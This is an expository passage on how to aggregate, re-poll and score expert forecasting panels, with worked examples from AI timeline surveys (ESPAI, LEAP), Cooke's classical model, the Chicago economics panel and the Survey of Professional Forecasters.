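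Anonymity is the only one of these remedies that addresses experts' reluctance to state their views publicly. An employee of an AI company might hesitate to call its product an extinction risk under their own name, and an academic might worry about looking alarmist or complacent. But named votes let the public follow each expert's record and may encourage panellists to think harder. An organiser can keep part of this benefit by giving each member a permanent code, so researchers can compare a person's answers over time without knowing who gave them.

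The economics panel's public votes cannot show how much reluctance to commit publicly affects the answers, because there is no anonymous group for comparison. An organiser could find out by publishing the names of a random half of a 40-member panel in each poll and promising the other half anonymity. With a typical "uncertain" rate of 21%, chance alone could produce a gap of 25 percentage points between the halves in a single poll. Over 50 statements, chance could produce an average gap of about 4 points if the answers were independent, and somewhat more in practice because each person would answer many times.

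## Combining individual answers into one verdict

Suppose five experts each give the probability that an event will happen within ten years. The organiser has also asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and knows their Brier scores on earlier questions.

| Expert | Probability | Confidence | Past Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 9 | 0.05 |
| B | 20% | 6 | 0.10 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 0.20 |
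| D | 70% | 4 | 0.20 |
| E | 80% | 5 | 0.25 |

The organiser can combine these answers in many ways. Some use odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 60% means odds of 60/40, or 1.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share agreeing | Three of the five answers are above 50% | 60% agree |
| Confidence-weighted share | C, D and E have 12 of the 27 confidence points | 44% agree |
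| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 47% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 60% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and convert back | 42% |
| Extremised median | Square the median's odds, from 1.5 to 2.25, and convert back | 69% |
| Accuracy-weighted mean | Weight each answer by 1 divided by the past Brier score | 29% |

The same answers make the event look likely under some rules and unlikely under others. The share agreeing is a proportion of panelists, while the other results are probabilities, so it would still be 60% if C, D and E had all answered 51%.

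The rules also react differently to extreme answers. If A had said 0.5% instead of 5%, the median would stay at 60% and the mean would fall by a point, to 46%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 42% to 31%. This greater sensitivity is an advantage if A has good reason to be so sure, and a weakness if A is overconfident.

### Averaging and extremising

The mean's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers, so the mean can never score worse than its members do on average, though it can easily score worse than the best of them. If the event happens, the five experts' squared errors average 0.37, while the mean's is 0.28. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.31 and 0.22. The median has no such guarantee, but a single extreme answer can't move it far, and it improved accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a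 2022 exercise with experts and superforecasters.

An average can be too timid when members have different evidence. When three experts who are each right 70% of the time independently agree, the chance that they are right is 93%, as an earlier example showed, but the average of their probabilities is only 70%. Extremising tries to correct for this by moving the average away from 50%:

New odds = (average odds)ᵃ

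Setting *a* to 3 gives the 93%. If all three members relied on the same paper, *a* should be 1. The organiser rarely knows how much evidence the members share, so they have to estimate *a* from past questions with known outcomes. If the panel leans the wrong way, extremising makes its error larger.

For quantities and dates, the organiser can average whole probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which neither expert considers plausible. Averaging the distributions weights the two experts equally and gives a range of roughly 0 to 11.

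The choice of method can also change the central estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Averaging their medians gave 533, but averaging their probability distributions gave a median close to the true figure of 200.

### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by accuracy. In this "classical model", the experts take a test, so the organiser does not need a long record of their past forecasts.

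1. **Calibration questions.** Experts answer about ten questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. They usually give a median and a 90% range for each.
2. **Statistical accuracy.** The organiser calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. On average, one answer in ten should fall outside a 90% range. Three or more out of ten would do so 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. The full test also checks the medians.
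3. **Information.** Experts with narrower ranges get a higher information score.
4. **Weights.** The organiser multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, and weights the others in proportion to their scores. The usual cutoff is the one that gives the combined forecast the best score.

An expert with a statistical accuracy of 0.4 and an information score of 1 gets a weight of 0.4 (0.4 × 1). An expert who gives narrower ranges but is less accurate, with scores of 0.001 and 3, gets only 0.003. Accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands, so experts who are often wrong can rarely make up for it by giving narrow ranges. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts and found that optimised weights went almost entirely to one or two of them.

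### Testing the weights on new questions

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies up to 2006. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the scoring formula from Cooke's own model and the same questions that had set the weights. Success on those questions doesn't show that the weights would work on others.

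Researchers can rarely score the forecasts a panel was set up to make, because the answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore split the calibration questions in 33 later studies. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20% and repeated this for every possible split. Accuracy weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and accuracy weights beat equal weights in 42.

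Most of this advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the accuracy-weighted forecasts had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss was modest, and the gain in information outweighed it under the scoring formula. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might prefer equal weights.

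Other researchers got weaker results when they left out one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that accuracy weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the analysis to 40.

Cooke objected that this test is biased against accuracy weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses land heads. The experts deserve equal weight. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert looks better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. Removing a head instead favors the second expert and produces the same error.

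The bias matters most when the experts are about equally good, because who gets the weight can then depend on one question. Holding out 20% of the questions should cause some of the same bias, and accuracy weights still performed better in most of those tests. The more serious problem is how unstable the weights can be. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from none to all of it across the splits. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that hold-out tests support the method in general, but not the weights of any particular panel.

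They also compared point forecasts. Averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 65% larger than accuracy-weighted distributions did, and 46% larger than equally weighted distributions did. The paper calls these reductions of 65% and 46%, but an error 65% larger has to fall by only 39% to close the gap. The two figures also imply that equal weighting's errors were only about 13% larger than accuracy weighting's, and the weights seem to have come from the same questions used to test them. Most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and averaging the distributions, which any panel can do without calibration questions.

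A panel on AI could weight its members' answers by how well they answer questions about next year's benchmark scores or chip sales. This test would be less useful for weighting forecasts about the economy in 2050, which draw on different knowledge.

### How ESPAI produces a date

The 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI also comes from a rule for combining answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of probabilities and years, and Grace and colleagues turned all the answers into one date in three steps.

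First, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the probability that machines will have reached the milestone by each year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves whose shape depends on two numbers. For each respondent they chose the curve that minimised

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where the *p*s are the person's probabilities and F(t) is the height of the curve after *t* years. They then averaged the heights of everyone's curves in each year. Finally, they found the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%.

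If one respondent gives a 10% chance that an AI milestone will be reached by 2050 and another gives 90%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2050, even though neither respondent thinks the chance is 50%.

Averaging the years directly would be much worse, because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for FAOL to have a 50% chance of happening, their median answer was 70 years and their mean was about 784,000.

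### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reran the 2023 analysis with different choices. The original analysis fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly. The combined result barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

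Two other changes mattered more. Adamczewski merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving each question equal weight, and took the median of the curves instead of the mean.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

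(Grace and colleagues' published date for a 50% chance of FAOL is 2116, slightly later than in this rerun.)

When the two questions stayed separate, the mean and the median gave very similar dates for a 50% chance, so merging the questions must account for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. Using the median instead of the mean mainly changes the early and late dates, because the median ignores how extreme a minority's answers are. For FAOL by 2040, for example, most respondents' curves are near zero, but a minority with high probabilities pulls up the mean. By 2100, the curves form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so few respondents are close to the average.

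Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement and chose it largely for convenience, since it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. The geometric mean of odds was unworkable because many of the curves reach zero or 100%, and a single such curve can determine the result.

The case for merging HLMI and FAOL was mainly about how people use the survey. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited it. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six reported only HLMI and one reported both. A single combined figure would stop readers from picking the date they prefer. But the combined date of 2073, like any average of the HLMI and FAOL dates, may not be an answer to either question.

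Adamczewski's advice to report a range is more persuasive. The suggested summary gives a 20% chance that automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and a fuller version adds how much the experts disagreed. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A single date hides the uncertainty and the disagreement. The range should include the probabilities, because "between 2048 and 2103" leaves out a 20% chance that automation becomes feasible earlier and a 20% chance that it comes later or never.

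### What a median hides

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and the US economy shows how much a stable median can hide. The study surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist forecast 2.5% annual growth for both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050.

Respondents also gave the 10th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts. For its main results, the Forecasting Research Institute took the median of each percentile across respondents. It also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, as ESPAI does. These are the resulting 80% ranges for the economists, some of which assume rapid AI progress by 2030.

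| Forecast | Median of each percentile | Averaged distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030 | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid progress | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.2% to 6.4% |
| Adults working or seeking work in 2050, rapid progress | 45.5% to 61% | 44.8% to 64.7% |

Averaged distributions are wider because they include disagreement between economists as well as each economist's own uncertainty. The extra width helps if experts' own ranges are too narrow, but the institute cites research showing that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. In Cooke's studies, though, about three-quarters of the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy, and Colson and Cooke report that averaging percentiles gave ranges that failed the same test in 18 of 33 studies.

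The researchers also asked why the economists disagreed. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, the researchers used each person's probability of rapid progress and their growth forecasts with and without that assumption to divide the total variance of the 2030 growth forecasts into four parts.

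| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

Nearly all the economists' disagreement was about AI's effects rather than its rate of progress. The middle half of their probabilities for the rapid scenario ran from 7% to 20%. But they expected growth to be only about 1 percentage point higher in that scenario, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Their central growth forecasts varied much more, with the middle half running from 2% to 3%.

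Because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, it counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of between 17% and 60%, and the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were 2.0% and 2.6%. The difference in probabilities would therefore change expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to overturn the result. The researchers also acknowledge that two people may imagine different kinds of AI under the same scenario. Someone who pictures a far more capable system than the description requires will forecast more growth, and the calculation will count that as disagreement about the economy too.

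The comparison with LEAP fits this explanation. In LEAP's shortened version, run in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but the median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both. Part of the difference in views on AI may come from the later date or the different respondents. Either way, someone who saw only the growth forecasts would conclude that the two groups agreed.

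### What to publish with a verdict

For the five experts at the start of this section, an organiser could write: "The median probability was 60% and the mean was 47%. The individual answers were 5%, 20%, 60%, 70% and 80%." Readers can then see that the panel is split and that the event looks likely by the median but not by the mean.

A larger panel can publish a chart of all the answers, or at least the range covered by the middle half. The chart is better because that range alone can hide two separate clusters, as with full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2100. If members gave ranges, the organiser should show how uncertain individuals are separately from how much they disagree. A margin of error for the average shows neither, and it shrinks as the panel grows even if members remain just as divided.

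The organiser should choose the main rule for combining answers, including any weights and cutoffs, before seeing the answers, to avoid picking whichever rule gives the most striking result. Reporting a second rule is most informative when it treats extreme answers differently from the first, such as the mean alongside the median. If the main result weights experts by accuracy, the organiser should also report the equally weighted result and the number of experts who received most of the weight.

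## Asking again to measure stability

When an organiser repeats a question, the panel's result can change because experts have changed their minds, because they answer inconsistently, or because different experts are answering. Only changes of mind show how experts respond to events, but all three can produce the same shift in the published figures.

### Splitting a shift into its parts

Suppose 100 people vote on a statement and another 100 vote on it a year later. Sixty of them are the same people.

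| Group | People | Agreed the first time | Agreed the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted both times | 60 | 30 (50%) | 33 (55%) |
| Voted only the first time | 40 | 16 (40%) | – |
| Voted only the second time | 40 | – | 26 (65%) |
| Everyone | 100 each time | 46% | 59% |

Agreement rose by 13 points. If *s* is the share of voters who took part both times, the shift splits into two parts:

Shift = s × (change among repeat voters) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' agreement − leavers' agreement)

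Here that is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25, so the repeat voters contributed 3 points and the change of people 10. Someone who has only the two totals can't calculate this split, however many people voted. Two large random samples of an unchanged profession would differ only by chance, but experts who answer surveys are rarely a random sample, and professions gain and lose members.

When someone answers the same question differently the second time, they may have changed their mind or may just be inconsistent. Suppose nine of the 60 repeat voters moved to "agree" and six moved away from it, making 15 switches in all. To find out how many people would switch through inconsistency alone, the organiser can ask the question again after two or three weeks in which nothing relevant has happened. If 12 of the 60 give a different answer in this retest, inconsistency could explain most of the 15 switches. The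 net gain of three would also be unremarkable, because if each switch were equally likely to go either way, 15 switches would split at least as unevenly as nine to six about 61% of the time.

People asked again after a day may remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a year, there has usually been some news, so a changed answer may reflect new information rather than an unstable opinion.

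### Repeated votes on the Chicago panel

The Clark Center Forum, the center's online archive, lists four polls in which the US panel voted again on old statements. The statements concern the 2009 stimulus, fracking, state pension debts and infrastructure, and the panel first voted on them between February 2012 and May 2013.

The stimulus statement was that US unemployment at the end of 2010 was lower than it would have been without the stimulus. In February 2012, 80% of the panel agreed and 4% disagreed (ThinkAdvisor, *The Stimulus Three Years On*, 2012). The 92% that Bryan Caplan quoted seems to be the same result without the members who didn't vote. In July 2014, 36 of the 37 economists who voted agreed (World Economic Forum, 2014), so agreement among voters had risen from about 92% to 97%.

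The rise in agreement between 2012 and 2014 came entirely from changes in who voted. Equitable Growth's *Well, a Nice-to-See Consensus on Fiscal Stimulus…* (2014) followed the doubters by name. In 2012 Caroline Hoxby had strongly disagreed, Ed Lazear had disagreed and Kenneth Judd had been uncertain. In 2014 Judd agreed, but Hoxby did not vote and Lazear had left the panel. Judd's switch was offset by that of Alberto Alesina of Harvard, who had agreed in 2012 and was the only dissenter in 2014.

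There is also more evidence about why Judd changed his answer than about why Alesina did. Judd was uncertain in 2012 because there had been "no serious study of this", so he may well have responded to later research. Alesina gave no explanation, according to Chicago Booth Review (2014). He may have seen new evidence, read the statement differently or made a slip.

The panel's views on fracking changed much more. In May 2012, about 30% of the panel agreed that cheap gas from fracking would significantly stimulate US exports. About two years later, 46% did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Economists Bring New Energy to Old Fracking Debate*. With votes weighted by confidence, agreement rose from 43% to 59% and disagreement fell from 39% to 27%.

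MDM's *Fracking Development Could Strengthen U.S. Manufacturing Exports* names four economists who switched. Janet Currie and Alan Auerbach went from "disagree" to "uncertain", Marianne Bertrand from "uncertain" to "agree", and Raj Chetty from "agree" to "uncertain". These changes left the number agreeing the same, so the increase must have come from other switchers, new members and people who had skipped one of the votes. At least one panellist, Anil Kashyap, said in the Clark Center Forum poll that he had learned something, and that he now thought the gains would be mainly local and US manufacturers would probably benefit.

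Skipped votes can quickly change which members of a panel are counted. The panel had the same 44 economists when it repeated its stimulus and fracking polls in the summer of 2014, but nine of them answered only one of the two repeats.

The Clark Center has also included the same two statements about AI in two separate US polls. The first is that AI will reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and the second is that it will make the returns to education substantially more uncertain. In the May 2026 poll, more than half of the confidence-weighted vote supported the statement on earnings and nearly 70% supported the one on education, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). The votes are public, so researchers could compare each person's answers across the two polls, as Equitable Growth did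 for the stimulus.

### Economists and philosophers over longer periods

Researchers have surveyed members of the American Economic Association about once a decade since 1976, reusing many of the same propositions. Respondents agree, agree with provisos or disagree. *Consensus Among Economists* (Fuller and Geide-Stevenson, 2003) found especially strong consensus on free trade and capital flows in the 2000 survey. *Consensus Among Economists* (Fuller and Geide-Stevenson, 2014) found somewhat more consensus overall in the 2011 survey, which had 568 responses. About 1,770 economists answered the next survey, in 2020 and 2021. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez, 2024) found that consensus had grown again, particularly on fiscal policy and income distribution.

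One of the larger shifts concerns inequality. The share of economists who thought the distribution should be more equal rose from 68% in 1990 to 86% in 2021, according to FEE, a free-market advocacy group. The whole shift could have happened without any economist changing their mind, because each survey drew a new sample and an economist who was 35 in 1990 was 66 by 2021. Suppose a fifth of the 2021 respondents had already been economists in 1990, and 68% of them still agreed. The total would reach 86% if 90.5% of the newer economists agreed.

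This hardly matters to a politician who wants to know what economists think now. But anyone who takes the shift as a sign that economists learned from thirty years of evidence could be wrong, since new economists may have held their views from the start.

Philosophers provide a better test because some of them answered twice. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020, when it reused all 30 original questions. It compared the two sets of answers for similar departments, the same departments and the same people.

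PhilPapers measures change by "swing", which adjusts for changes in how many people pick any of the listed answers. An answer's relative strength is its share minus the average share of all the listed answers, and its swing is the change in relative strength. If one of two answers rises from 50% to 54% while the other falls from 30% to 28%, the first answer's relative strength goes from 10 to 13 points, a swing of 3. These are three of the largest swings.

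| Answer | Comparable departments | Same people |
|---|---|---|
| Logic should be non-classical, departing from some standard rules | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Whether someone "knows" something depends on the context of the claim | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Don't divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five | 3.1 | 5.9 |

Turnover could also shift opinion in the opposite direction from individual changes of mind. For one comparison, the organisers excluded people who had answered both surveys and calculated how opinion in departments had changed. Opinion among the remaining respondents shifted towards belief in a priori knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience, while the people who answered twice moved away from it. Views that gained more from turnover than from individual changes were often more popular among younger philosophers.

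Most swings among the same people were under 2 points. The organisers took this as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. This support is weaker than it looks because a swing is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Shifting dates for human-level AI

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts to the ones they gave in 2016. They also surveyed a new group of AI researchers.

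| Comparison | 50% chance in the 2016 survey | 50% chance in the 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |
| All 2016 respondents and the new group | 2058 | 2060 |

The 14-year shift among the 49 was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. Zhang and colleagues describe the separate samples as showing stability, but those samples also answered different questions. The 2016 respondents forecast HLMI, which covers every task. The new group forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, which is an easier milestone. If researchers' views had stayed the same, we would expect the new group to give an earlier date. The easier milestone may therefore have masked a move towards later dates.

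A forecast date can also move when the respondent's answer stays the same. If someone answers "in 40 years" in both surveys, the implied date moves by the time between them, here about three years. That could account for the whole shift from 2058 to 2060. A forecaster who has learned nothing new should usually keep the date and reduce the number of years.

The 49 were only 14% of the original respondents. People who had been undergraduates in Asia tend to expect human-level AI sooner, and they made up 14% of those who replied to the new invitation and 29% of those who did not. Matching shows how these 49 changed, but the others may have changed differently.

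The better-known shift came later, between the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, when the date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for FAOL became 48 years earlier. Most of the 32 narrower tasks in both waves also got earlier dates. The wording probably contributed little, because the questions were nearly identical. Even if a question produces dates that are too late, it can still measure a change, provided the error is about the same each time.

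The change in the sample is a bigger problem. AI Impacts recruited authors from twice as many conferences in 2023 as in 2022. Researchers at the added conferences may already have been more optimistic about AI, which would bring most of the dates forward just as a general change of mind would. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, so many researchers probably did change their minds, but we can't tell from the totals how much of the 13-year shift this explains. Comparing only authors from the conferences used in both waves would help, though asking the 2022 respondents again would have been better.

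### Large individual moves behind LEAP's small shift

LEAP asked its members about AI's effect on society by 2040 in summer 2025 and again between April and May 2026. Each member divided 100% among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture; and level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. A member's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities that member gave them. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these averages for people who answered both times.

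| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than one. Even if nobody else had moved, the average change, ignoring direction, would be more than 0.26 levels, which is larger than the net shift among experts.

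Staying within one level is also a lenient test of stability. In 2026 the gap between the average expert and the average member of the public was 0.81 levels, so an expert could have adopted the public's view and still counted as stable. The experts look less stable when measured by the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level, which rose from 38% to 53%.

If the individual changes follow a bell curve, the 15% and 11% imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. With 264 people, chance would then usually move the average by less than 0.11 levels. The overall rise was larger than that, so it is unlikely to be the result of random inconsistency, which mostly cancels out in a group this size. Inconsistency could still explain many of the individual moves. A retest could show how many, using this relationship:

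Variance of changes over nine months = variance of real changes + variance of changes in a short retest

Suppose LEAP repeated the question after a few weeks and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.6. The variance of real changes would be 0.81 − 0.36, or 0.45, a little over half of the total. If the retest standard deviation were 0.9, we would have no sign that members had really moved by different amounts, though the average shift would remain. LEAP surveys its members every month, so it could retest a random group of them without setting up a new study.

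### When stability is a fault

A panel's verdict may stay the same after important new evidence because its members aren't paying attention. The Clark Center's verdict on AI and growth barely changed between 2023 and late 2025, even though AI improved greatly. That could be reasonable if the economists had expected AI to improve but were unsure how much that would do for the economy. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study also disagreed most about that effect. But an economist who doubted in 2023 that AI would get much better should probably have changed their answer.

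Zhang and colleagues' results raise the same problem. The date by which surveyed researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 one, while the date for human-level AI hardly changed. This could be sensible, since human-level AI depends on AI mastering the hardest tasks, and writing a novel may not be one of them. Or the surveyed researchers may have failed to connect the two forecasts.

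An organiser can test this by asking panellists in advance how they would respond to a surprise. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Suppose a panellist agrees with that 50% and also gives a 20% chance that METR's longest estimate at the end of 2026 will exceed five hours. The organiser then asks what probability the panellist would give for 2030 if the estimate exceeds five hours, and what probability if it doesn't.

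| Year-end estimate | Chance | Planned probability for 2030 | Planned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above five hours | 20% | 70% | +20 points |
| Five hours or less | 80% | 45% | −5 points |

The planned answers, weighted by the chance of each outcome, have to average to the current 50%, and these do (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50). So the more a panellist expected an outcome, the smaller the change it can justify in their answer.

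After the outcome, the organiser asks about 2030 again and calculates:

Update ratio = actual change / planned change

If the estimate exceeds five hours and the panellist now says 52%, the ratio is 2/20, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 means the panellist moved as much as they said they would, and a ratio near zero means they hardly moved. A ratio above 1 means they moved more than they said they would, and a negative ratio means they moved in the opposite direction to the one they predicted.

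One person's ratio is unreliable. If answers typically vary by 10 points in a short retest, a planned change of 20 points is only twice the noise. Averaging over 100 panellists whose inconsistencies are independent reduces the noise to about 1 point. A panel that planned to move by 20 points and moved by 2 would then clearly have underreacted. The organiser should also ask panellists why they didn't move as planned. Perhaps METR found a fault in its test after publishing the estimate, in which case they were right not to.

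Panels can also change their answers too much. If someone starts with a probability *p* and updates correctly, the squares of their later changes should add up to no more than p(1 − p), on average over many questions. For a starting probability of 50%, the limit is 0.25. If a panellist then switches between 40% and 60% every month, each switch adds 0.04, and the total passes the limit after seven switches. One such case is weak evidence, but if a panel exceeds the limit on average across dozens of questions, its members are reacting to noise or answering inconsistently.

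The update ratio compares panellists only with their own plans. A panellist who planned to move by 2 points and did so, when the evidence justified 20, would get a perfect ratio of 1. The mistake would show up only if someone scored the forecasts against what happened.

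## Scoring panels in economics, politics and technology

Researchers have checked forecasts by economists, political scientists and engineers against later events. The records are hard to compare because researchers can make a panel look better or worse by their choice of questions, baseline and when to score the forecasts.

### How to score a panel

A fair score follows four rules.

1. Fix the questions, the baselines and the way to settle each question before anyone knows the outcomes.
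2. Score every question whose deadline has passed, including the embarrassing ones.
3. Compare the panel with a baseline or another group only on questions that both answered.
4. When several outcomes depend on the same event, count them as less evidence than the same number of separate outcomes.

Unless scoring rules are fixed in advance, experts can explain away their misses. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s, found that people whose forecasts had failed often claimed to have been "almost right", according to the blog post *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. For example, they argued that the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved Soviet communism. People whose forecasts had come true very rarely admitted that they had been "almost wrong". Giving credit for near misses afterward would therefore mostly help those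 who were wrong.

A baseline should use only the information that the panel had. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared economists with simple statistical rules that he refitted every quarter to the figures published by then. Statistical agencies later revise many of those figures, so he scored the forecasts against five versions of them. The economists' typical error for current-quarter growth was 1.4 percentage points against the first published figures and 1.9 against the figures available in 2010. Against the 2010 figures, they still did better than the simple rules, but by a smaller margin.

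The second rule refers to deadlines because questions often resolve early in only one direction. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening within ten years, and those chances are right. After five years, about ten events have happened. Nobody can yet rule out the other 90, so every resolved question has the answer "yes". Anyone who scored only the resolved questions would conclude that events the panel called 20% likely always happen.

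*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus, an open forecasting website, using 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had already happened while their deadlines were still in the future. Including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more likely at any given forecast, which is a lot for under 2% of the questions.

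A current example is an index of threats to US democracy that the academic group Bright Line Watch runs on Metaculus. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events it was tracking for 2025–2026 had occurred, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The rest generally cannot resolve as "no" until the end of December, so a score calculated in August would have covered almost only events that had occurred.

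Accurate scoring also depends on someone noticing that an event has happened. One question in the index asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign. Metaculus forecasters were still giving it a 7% chance when two AI forecasting systems found that a recently retired vice admiral had filed to run for Congress months earlier. If nobody had noticed, the 7% forecast would have received an excellent score.

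Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their studies' results, deals with this by comparing each person's predictions with the average prediction on the same questions. According to its *Top Forecasters* (2025), the platform ranks people by their average error only if they have made at least ten numerical forecasts, across at least five studies, that it can check against results.

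When outcomes are linked, a record contains less evidence than its number of questions suggests. If 20 questions concern one election, a single surprising result may settle most of them. The formula for shared errors among panellists also applies to questions. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors on different questions, 69 questions provide about as much evidence as 9 independent ones. A scorer can group questions by the event they depend on and recalculate the score with each group left out in turn. If leaving out one election changes the conclusion, the score is weak evidence of the panel's general skill.

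### The US economy up to a year ahead

One of the longest records comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). Every quarter since 1968, economists who forecast for a living have predicted US growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures for the current quarter and the next four. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run the survey since 1990.

Stark scored the panel's forecasts from 1985 to 2007 against several baselines. The "no change" baseline repeats the last quarter's figure. An autoregression predicts a figure from its own recent values, using the pattern of the previous 15 years. For example, if growth has usually slowed after a strong quarter, the autoregression predicts a slowdown after the next one. This table shows the panel's skill, meaning how much smaller its typical error was than each baseline's, as a share of the baseline's error.

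| Forecast | Against no change, current quarter | Against no change, four quarters ahead | Against autoregression, current quarter | Against autoregression, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Inflation | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Unemployment | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 10-year interest rate (from 1993) | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. Using the average squared error itself would make the same record look more impressive, raising the first figure for growth from 0.32 to 0.54.

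The economists easily beat "no change" on growth because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter. Their growth forecasts clearly beat the autoregression only for the current quarter. Four quarters ahead, the 2% difference could easily be chance (p = 0.71). "No change" is much harder to beat for long-term interest rates, and the economists did no better than it four quarters ahead. Their best record was on unemployment, where they beat both baselines at every horizon.

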